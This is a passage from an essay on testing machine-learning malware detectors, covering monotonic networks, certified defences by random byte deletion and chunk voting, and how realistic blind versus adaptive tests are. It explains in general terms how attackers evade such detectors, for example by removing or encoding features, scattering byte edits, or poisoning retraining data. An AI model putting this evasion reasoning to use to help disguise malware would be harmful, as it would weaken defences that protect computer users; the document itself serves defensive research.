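where $f(x)$ is the maliciousness score and $\sigma$ is an activation function that never decreases, such as $\max(0, \cdot)$. All the weights in $W$ and $v$ are zero or positive, while the constants $b$ and $c$ can have any sign. Adding features to a program gives a vector $x'$ that is at least as large as $x$ in every position. Multiplying by non-negative weights preserves this order, so $Wx' + b \ge Wx + b$. Applying $\sigma$ and then $v$ preserves it too, which gives $f(x') \ge f(x)$. In a deeper network, the same step repeats at each layer.

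The result holds for any number of additions and any way of choosing them, even if the attacker knows every weight. Suppose the three features are (1) sends text messages, (2) contains a readable network address and (3) uses a common advertising library, and the network computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 + x_3 - 1), \quad f = h_1 + h_2$$

It flags any program that scores at least 2.

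| Program | Vector | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, unaltered | 1,1,0 | 2 | 0 | 2, flagged |
| Malware, library added | 1,1,1 | 2 | 1 | 3, flagged |
| Malware, address removed | 1,0,0 | 1 | 0 | 1, missed |
| Malware, encoded inside a harmless app | 0,0,1 | 0 | 0 | 0, missed |
| Benign messaging app | 1,0,1 | 1 | 0 | 1, passed |

The guarantee does not cover removing the address. The same derivation with the inequality reversed shows that removing a feature can never raise the score, so an attacker who removes features never makes detection more likely. Encoding the malicious part removes all its features at once, and the classifier then scores only the app around it. PEberus, which attackers defeated with hidden payloads in the 2020 MLSEC contest, included a model of this kind.

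### What the guarantee costs

A network with this guarantee must also flag every benign program that has all the features of some detected malware. In the example, a messaging app that contained a readable address and used the advertising library would score 3. An ordinary network could learn to lower that score if the app had some other feature, but in a non-negative network no feature can lower the score.

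Two teams entered non-negative networks, NNNN and NNWC, in the 2019 challenge. The table gives the results that Verwer and colleagues report for them on unaltered programs. The share of benign programs flagged is an estimate from the other two columns that assumes equal numbers of benign and malicious files.

| Defence | Malware missed | Benign programs flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | About 11% | 0.913 |
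| GRAMS (adversarial training) | 8.0% | About 11% | 0.905 |
| NNNN | 5.4% | About 20% | 0.883 |
| NNWC | 10.8% | About 14% | 0.880 |

No attack in the contest raised either network's evasion rate above these values, as the proof implies for attacks that only add features. This confirms that the teams built the networks correctly, but it is little evidence of how the networks would perform against attackers who can do more than add features.

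The gap of about 0.02 in F1 understates the loss in performance. NNWC made more errors of both kinds than GRAMS did, and NNNN caught more malware only by flagging nearly twice as many benign programs. NNNN was also about 200 times as large as NNWC, so size alone doesn't seem to eliminate the loss. However, different teams trained these networks, and other choices they made may explain part of the gap. *DRSM* (2023), by Saha, Wang and colleagues, reports an accuracy of only 88.36% for a non-negative version of MalConv, a well-known network that reads a file's raw bytes.

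The guarantee can also fail if a network computes separate benign and malicious scores and converts them to probabilities with softmax, which depends on the difference between the two. If an added feature raises the malicious score by 1 and the benign score by 3, the program looks more benign even though all the weights are positive. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) reports that the non-negative network in the first MLSEC contest had this fault.

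### The features must not fall either

The proof assumes that adding something to a program never lowers a feature's value. This is true of features that record whether a function is present, but not of proportions. If a byte pattern makes up 10 of the 1,000 patterns in a file and an attacker appends 1,000 others, its share falls from 1% to 0.5%, while its count stays at 10. PEberus therefore used absolute counts in its monotonic model (one whose score never falls when a feature rises), as *Against All Odds* explains.

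Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state the general rule that if a classifier is monotonic and no permitted transformation of a program can lower any feature, then no sequence of those transformations can turn a detection into a miss. They also prove a converse, that any robust detector becomes monotonic after a suitable conversion of its features. Their proof builds the conversion from the robust detector's own scores, so it doesn't help anyone find such a detector.

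To apply the rule, the researchers chose 40 features that are hard to lower without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections in the file and the number of imported functions. The guarantee may therefore hold against criminals who buy finished malware, but not against those who write it. The researchers ran eight attacks, for up to a minute each, on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught. "Withstood" is the share of these files for which all eight attacks failed.

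| Features | Classifier | Area under ROC curve | Withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen by hand | Ordinary network | 89.9% | 100% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotonic network | 69.0% | 100% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER | Ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER | Monotonic network | 87.4% | 71.5% |

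On EMBER features, which include the proportions of different bytes, the monotonic network did worse than the ordinary one on both detection performance and robustness. On the hand-picked features, monotonicity lowered detection performance by 16 to 21 points and raised robustness by at most one point. Most of the difference in results seems to have come from the choice of features. The attacks lasted only one minute, so it's still possible that a stronger attacker would have broken the ordinary classifiers but not the monotonic ones.

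The same team also tried to cover replacements. Suppose an attacker can swap one API call for another that does the same job. One count falls and the other rises, but their sum stays the same, so a classifier can safely use the sum. Their system, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of altered malware. With 1,033 examples, it reached an area under the ROC curve of 93.0% on EMBER features and withstood attacks on 96.0% of files. The proof for ERDALT requires a complete list of the ways the attacker's transformations can change the features, so Gimenez and colleagues call the system only empirically robust. A defender who has no examples of an attack can't use ERDALT against it.

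### Deleting most of the file at random

Other certificates limit how much of a file the attacker can change, rather than the kind of change. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) make many copies of a file, delete each byte of each copy with a fixed probability $p$, classify what remains of each copy with MalConv, and take the majority label. They trained MalConv on files thinned in the same way. With $p = 99.5\%$, only about one byte in 200 remains.

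The certificate is a number $r$. An attacker who inserts, deletes or replaces up to $r$ bytes, anywhere in the file, can't change the verdict. To see why, suppose an attacker has replaced $r$ bytes. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all of them, and the remaining bytes carry no trace of the attack. The attack can therefore affect at most a share $1 - p^r$ of the copies. If a share $\mu$ of the original file's copies look malicious, at least $\mu - 1 + p^r$ of the altered file's copies do too. Requiring this to be at least one half gives

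$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \mu)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for any mixture of the three kinds of edit. With $p = 0.995$, $r$ is 138 bytes if all copies agree ($\mu = 1$) and 101 bytes if 90% agree. A detector can only estimate $\mu$ from a sample of copies, so the certificate has a small probability of being wrong, and the defender sets that probability in advance.

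| Bytes deleted | Accuracy, unaltered files | Median certified change | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | – | – |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

The last column follows from the formula with $\mu = 1$. The medians nearly reach it, so a more confident classifier would hardly raise them. Larger certificates require deleting more of the file, which eventually ruins accuracy. How much accuracy falls also depends on the data. On a second dataset, VTFeed, deleting 99% of bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

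A defender can get around the limit by protecting only malware, since attackers rarely want a benign file flagged. Huang and colleagues raised the median for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes, with no loss of accuracy, by lowering the number of votes needed to flag a file. According to the formula, this means flagging a file when only about 5% of its copies look malicious.

Whether a guarantee covering a hundred-odd bytes is enough depends on the attack. Huang and colleagues point out that 83% of matches with a widely used set of hand-written malware rules depend on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could evade most of those rules with changes of that size. But 137 bytes is only 0.06% of a typical file in their data, and attacks on trained classifiers often add thousands. When Gibert and colleagues let an attacker insert 4,096 bytes after the file's headers, a MalConv protected by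 random deletion caught 77.2% of the altered malware, compared with 35.6% for ordinary MalConv, but no certificate covers a change of that size.

### Voting by chunks

De-randomised smoothing covers much larger changes if they are in one place. Saha and colleagues divide a file into a fixed number of chunks, while Gibert and colleagues use chunks of a fixed size. A network classifies each chunk separately, and the file gets the majority label. This stage is not random, so the certificate has no chance of error.

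Suppose a file has 100 chunks of 512 bytes, of which 80 look malicious and 20 benign. A block of $p$ overwritten bytes touches at most

$$\Delta = \left\lceil \frac{p}{512} \right\rceil + 1$$

chunks, and each one that flips from malicious to benign narrows the margin by two votes. The margin is 60, so the attacker can overwrite up to 30 chunks without changing the verdict (a tie counts as malicious). The certificate therefore covers any block of up to 14,848 bytes. Inserted bytes add new votes but leave the old ones alone, provided that the detector first pads each section of the file to a whole number of chunks. The margin then shrinks by only one vote per chunk, and the certificate covers an insertion of up to 30,208 bytes.

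The certificate is much weaker against scattered edits. If the attacker changes one byte in each of 31 chunks classified as malicious, and each flips to benign, the file is classified as benign by 51 votes to 49. The certificate covers nearly 15,000 neighbouring bytes but not 31 separate ones, whereas random deletion covers more than 100 bytes wherever they are. Huang and colleagues object that many published attacks are not confined to one block.

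Certified accuracy is the share of files that a detector labels correctly and for which the certificate covers a change of the given size. For MalConv with 512-byte chunks, which was 96.06% accurate on unaltered files, Gibert and colleagues report:

| Changed bytes as a share of file size | Overwritten block | Inserted block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.49% | 94.94% |
| 20% | 88.21% | 93.68% |
| 40% | 62.49% | 88.49% |
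| 50% | 0% | 85.57% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.06% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Once the attacker inserts as many bytes as the file already has, the new chunks can outvote the old ones. This is easy because a malware author has little reason to keep a file small. Encrypting the malicious part also falls outside both kinds of certificate, because it changes most of the bytes.

Within its limits, the certificate gives information that a test can't. Gibert and colleagues combined several known attacks into one and ran it on 500 malicious files. Ordinary MalConv caught 33.0% of the altered files, random deletion 66.0% and chunk voting 85.2%. For chunk voting, they also calculated that changes of that size could not have brought detection below 81.6%, whatever bytes they used.

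### Certified detectors in 2026

Some newer work applies smoothing to features instead of bytes. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, divide the EMBER features into groups, set a random selection of groups to zero, add noise to a tenth of the remaining features, and take a vote over 50 such copies. Accuracy on unaltered files was 99.81%, slightly above the undefended classifier's 99.75%, so the method does not appear to reduce accuracy on these files.

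The certificate, however, is doubtful. Giri and colleagues calculate it with a formula that other researchers proved for noise on every feature. Their method leaves most features in each copy without noise, so a tiny change to one of them could flip most of the votes. Even a valid certificate of this type would be hard to use, because it covers only changes that keep the feature vector within a certain distance of the original. In their worked example that distance is 0.23, and adding one byte to a program changes its file size, one of the features, by 1. The attack test doesn't show whether the defense works either, because the tool they used to rewrite malware barely affected the undefended classifier, which still caught 99.80% of the files.

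The broadest comparison is less favourable to certified detectors. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same data and scored each on accuracy, performance on later files, robustness and speed. Boosted trees on EMBER features came first with an average of 0.86 out of 1, and an ordinary network called BBDnn came second with 0.85. The best certifiable detector, a chunk-voting version of BBDnn, scored 0.80.

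On robustness alone, BBDnn scored 0.79 and its chunk-voting version 0.58, while MalConv scored 0.18 and its chunk-voting version 0.11. These results seem to contradict those from 2024. The most likely reason is that the robustness score covers insertions of up to several megabytes, far more than chunk voting can certify. The chunks were apparently also larger, at 32,768 bytes, which leaves fewer votes per file. BBDnn reads only the first 100 kilobytes, so much of the inserted material may never have reached it. The results do not contradict the certificates, but they show that a detector with a guarantee against small changes can do worse than an ordinary one against large changes.

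Ponte and colleagues lacked the resources to attack the certifiable detectors directly, so they used samples built against the other detectors, which probably makes the certifiable ones look more robust than they are. Computing time also limits the use of certifiable detectors. Judging by its speed score, MalConv with random deletion took about 1.7 seconds per file on an ordinary processor when it used 100 thinned copies. Certifying a file takes about 4,000 copies, or more than a minute at that rate, while MLSEC allowed detectors five seconds.

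## How realistic is a test in which the defender knows nothing of the attack?

Mathematical guarantees cover too few kinds of change to replace testing, so it matters how well blind tests predict a classifier's performance in use. Spelled out, the argument by Li and colleagues that the AICS 2019 challenge is realistic has three steps:

1. A real defender does not know the attacker's method, the changes the attacker can make or the altered files.
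2. A test that reveals these things sets an easier task than the one the defender really faces.
3. A blind test is therefore closer to practice.

A defender cannot have the altered files in advance, because they don't exist until the attacker makes them. The defender often doesn't know the method either. The manipulation set is the easiest part to anticipate, because the file format and the need to keep the program working limit what an attacker can do. On Android, for example, Li and colleagues concluded that nobody can directly change the Drebin features for the permissions an app uses, because those features depend on two other groups of features.

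Detectors did much worse in most experiments that withheld an attack from training. In one of the exceptions, detectors resisted the APG attack better after training on the stronger REPLICANT attack than after training on APG itself.

The third step doesn't follow from the other two. A test can hide what real attackers hide and still differ from practice in other ways, and it can also hide more than they do. Li and colleagues' own first principle is that defenders should learn as much as they can about attacks and simulate what they can't learn. A blind test represents what a defender knows when an attack first arrives, but the defender may soon learn more.

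### Attackers can study the product

A malware author can install a popular antivirus product, try an altered file on it and revise the file until the product no longer detects it. The AICS organisers did not adapt their samples to the entries, so a score on a fixed test set like theirs probably overstates how well a product would detect malware from attackers who study that product.

Many real systems give attackers little to study. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes Facebook's four layers of spam defence. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, the third for unusual behaviour, and only the fourth for forbidden content. A spammer has to get past all four and usually can't tell which one blocked a post. Facebook may also respond differently to the same post at different times. A test that gives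 attackers no feedback imitates these conditions reasonably well.

Attackers can test malware against a detector more easily than they can test phishing pages. An attacker who wants to know whether a commercial phishing detector has caught a page has to subscribe to the product, visit the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. An antivirus program on the attacker's own computer returns a verdict within seconds, and the attacker can repeat the test as often as they like. A live contest in which attackers can query the detector is therefore a more realistic test of such antivirus products than a fixed test set.

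### Defenders can update

A blind test doesn't measure how detection recovers after a new attack appears. Contestants submit a classifier once, but antivirus companies collect new samples and change their products. When Dell'Orco and colleagues uploaded disguised Android malware to VirusTotal, most of the recovery in detection came within two days.

It still measures the period before the update, when the first victims receive the malware. Let $w$ be the share of infection attempts that take place in that period. The overall evasion rate is then

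$$E = w\, e_{\text{before}} + (1-w)\, e_{\text{after}}$$

where $e_{\text{before}}$ is roughly what a blind test measures and $e_{\text{after}}$ is the rate once the company has updated its product. Suppose the two rates are 60% and 10%. If a criminal sends out the same malware for weeks and only a fifth of the attempts come before the update, $E$ is 20%. If four fifths come before it, $E$ is 50%. For malware that its author uses once, against a single organisation, $w$ is 1 and the update comes too late to help. How much the blind result matters thus depends on the kind of attack the defender expects.

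Updating a classifier can also make it easier to evade. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) retrained a classifier after adding altered malware with false labels. These files made up only 0.5% of the training data, but the evasion rate rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. Companies that automatically label files from scanner results could make this mistake without anyone tampering with their data, because malware that evades every scanner would be labeled benign.

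### Defenders know the common techniques

Defenders can read the same research as attackers and train on published examples. Košťál and Jureček released 44,347 altered Windows files sorted by malware family and 33,596 sorted by type. Over 90% of the files in each set evaded an unhardened EMBER classifier. A developer today may not know the next attack but should be prepared for these files.

This is a good objection to tests that prevent defenders from using what they know, as the AICS challenge partly did by replacing feature names with codes. But it is a poor reason to avoid keeping the attack itself secret, since MLSEC contestants could use any data, features and published research even though they did not know what files would arrive.

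A defender may also fail to stop a technique it already knows. The team with the winning attack of 2020 used an approach it had already published. Apruzzese and colleagues found phishers fooling a commercial detector with distorted text and logos, a decades-old type of trick. A blind test can therefore be informative even if every attack in it belongs to a known type.

### Impossible programs and missing benign files

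Organisers who alter feature vectors directly may create samples that match no working program, as the AICS organisers did in the first version of their test set. Park and Yener distinguish such vectors from altered programs, which they call an immediate threat because someone can run them. A vector that a classifier misclassifies may still point to a weakness that a real program could exploit, so a developer should investigate it. But it does not count as an evasion without a matching program, and a low score on impossible vectors could make a good classifier look bad. Organisers can avoid the problem by altering files and running them before scoring, as MLSEC did, though this takes more work.

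The AICS challenge also had no benign files. Its task was to sort malware into types, which analysts do in practice after something else has detected the malware. We can therefore learn little from the result about detection, where false alarms can cancel out the benefit of a defence.

The Android experiments by Li and colleagues show how large the effect can be. Their strongest defence raised detection of apps altered with the Grosse attack from 1.13% to 99.38%. It also raised the share of benign apps flagged from 0.32% to 2.46%. Suppose that a share $q$ of all scanned apps is malware altered in this way and the rest are benign. The defence adds more detections than false alarms only if

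$$q\,(0.9938 - 0.0113) > (1-q)\,(0.0246 - 0.0032)$$

which means that $q$ must be above 2.1%, or about one app in 47. A missed infection usually costs more than a false alarm, so the defence could be worthwhile at a lower share. Still, a test without benign files would show only the first of these improvements and none of its price.

### What real attackers seem to do

A test's realism also depends on whether its attackers behave like criminals. In *Against All Odds*, Quiring and colleagues report that five attackers took part in the 2020 MLSEC contest and that most seemed to build their files without machine learning in mind. They relied on expert knowledge of Windows programs and static analysis. One signed the malware with home-made certificates, which got 18% of the files past the winning detector, PEberus. Another used an automated search to choose benign content to add, but got none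 past it.

Five attackers are a small sample, and the rules may have influenced their methods. The organisers used the number of queries to break ties, which discouraged anyone from running a long automated search. Direct evidence of this effect comes from the phishing contest of 2021, which Apruzzese and colleagues analysed with data from its organisers. The winning team, two researchers from Kaspersky, had planned to build copies of the detectors by querying them many times. They dropped the plan when they saw that the leader had used only a few hundred queries.

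The same contest shows that the number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors:

| Place | Queries | People and time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two people, finished on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Not published |
| 3 | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Not published, probably automated |

The winners waited to see how others did, so they can't have worked for all 42 days. But they probably spent more time than the person who came third, who used nearly twice as many queries. A criminal who can query a detector for free would have little reason to prefer the winners' method to the automated one that came fourth.

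Evidence is harder to get outside contests. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The search term "evasion" gave two results and "adversarial machine learning" gave six. They then examined pages that were hard for a security company's phishing detector to classify. The detector had processed hundreds of thousands of inputs in July 2022 and referred 9,174 to analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate evasions. Most of those 100 used simple tricks such as blurring or cropping a logo or changing the style of a company's name. The other 4,500 or so were merely unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

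The researchers concluded that these attackers probably did not compute gradients, but the study could have missed some who did because it covered only pages the detector was uncertain about. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident score and never reached an analyst, so the sample leaves out the most successful attacks of every kind. In slides for a talk on the paper, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

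Later work has added little data. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, mostly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE, and points out that academics carried out some of them without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on detecting network intrusions, notes the lack of evidence that real intruders use gradients, citing earlier work by Apruzzese and others.

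Attackers have a plausible economic reason to keep things simple. In an exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that finding an adversarial example is less expensive than building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them. Berlin also asked why a company should prioritise adversarial examples when many more common attacks already get through.

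Unseen attacks still matter when real attackers use simple tricks, because a defender who has never seen a simple trick is as unprepared for it as for a sophisticated one. An attacker can also search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one at each step. If anything, the evidence on real attackers counts against tests that use only gradient-based attacks.

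The observations of attackers date from 2020 to 2022, before AI systems could write and revise large programs with little help. Berlin's comment suggests why this could matter. If AI makes it easy to produce many different disguises, defenders will encounter unfamiliar ones more often, and results on unseen attacks will become more relevant. If AI also makes it easy to study a detector and revise malware until it evades detection, attackers may adapt far more than they did in 2022, and fixed test sets will become less realistic. Both changes seem likely to me, but I can't estimate their size because none of these studies measured either.

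### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Many researchers would also object to blind tests on the grounds that developers should assume an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) bases this position on Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, under which a system must stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A trained classifier is a poor secret by this standard, because retraining takes time and every answer reveals something about the model.

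Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, except as a bare minimum. This criticism applies to the AICS challenge, whose organisers knew nothing about the entries, but not to blind testing in general, which restricts what the defender knows rather than what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues also warn developers not to test only with the attacks used in training, which is a reason to have blind tests.

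The two approaches answer different questions. Suppose a share $p_a$ of attackers use attack $a$, which has evasion rate $e_a$ against a given classifier. Typical performance is the average

$$T = \sum_a p_a e_a$$

For worst-case performance, let $v_{a,i}$ be 1 if attack $a$ gets malicious file $i$ past the classifier and 0 if it doesn't. With $n$ files,

$$W = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_a v_{a,i}$$

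This counts a file as missed if any attack succeeds with it, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends.

In an example with 100 malicious files and three attacks, attack A succeeds with files 1 to 30, attack B with files 21 to 40, and attack C with none. $W$, the share of files with which at least one attack succeeds, is 40%. $T$, the average success rate weighted by how often attackers use each attack, is 16.7% if they use all three equally often. If 98% of attackers use C and 1% use each of the others, $T$ falls to 0.5% and $W$ stays at 40%.

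An organisation that wants protection from ordinary crime should care mostly about $T$, while one that expects a skilled and patient attacker should care about $W$. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Carlini and colleagues accept that the purpose of a defence should shape its evaluation, and that any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs may be too much where attacks are rare and errors do little harm.

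A blind contest estimates $T$ well only if its entrants choose attacks in roughly the same proportions as criminals do, and nobody knows those proportions. An adaptive test gives a lower limit for $W$, since a better attacker might get more files through. Blind tests are especially bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who knows the system can search for it.

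### Hiding the attack but not the defence

A single test can serve both purposes if the organisers hide the attack from the defender and show the defence to the attacker. Attackers need a complete defence before they can design an adaptive attack, so the order of events would not have to change. Defenders would submit finished classifiers, with thresholds that give the same false positive rate on hidden benign files. Several independent teams would then receive the code and parameters and have a fixed time to alter working malware. McFadden and colleagues did something similar in the laboratory when they gave a white-box attacker changes they had withheld from training.

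Organisers could learn more by running the attack in two stages. In the first, attackers would get only yes-or-no answers from the classifier, and in the second they would get its code. The difference in evasion rates would show how much protection secrecy provides. Afterwards, the organisers could give defenders the files from half of the attack teams, let them retrain their classifiers, and test those on files from the other half. This would measure how much retraining helps against attackers whose work the defender hasn't seen.

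The main drawback of adaptive testing is the skilled labour it requires. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes reading each paper for reasons why its defence might fail and then developing attacks to exploit them. That is much slower than running one file of altered samples against every entry, so organisers might have to limit the second stage to a few finalists. Companies may also refuse to share their code. The results apply only to the version tested; if the defender later changes the classifier, it needs testing with a new adaptive attack.

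The table compares this proposal with existing designs.

| Test design | Attack new to the defender | Attacker can adapt to the defence | Working programs | False alarms count | Defender can update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICS 2019 challenge | Yes | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| Robust Malware Detection Challenge, 2019 | Search method only | No | Not checked | Yes | No |
| MLSEC, 2020 and 2021 | Files new, many techniques known | Yes, through queries | Yes, checked in a sandbox | Only in the entry test | No |
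| Android competition of 2025, Tracks 1 and 2 | No | Yes, through a fixed search | Track 2 only, not fully checked | Yes, up to a 1% limit | No |
| Laboratory tests that withhold attacks | Yes, in part | Often, with full knowledge | Sometimes | Usually | Rarely |
| Malware that appeared later | Yes | Not to the classifier tested | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Altered malware sent to antivirus products | Partly | Rarely | Usually | Rarely | Yes |
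| Proposed: attack hidden, defence shown | Yes | Yes, with full knowledge | Yes | Yes | In a second round |
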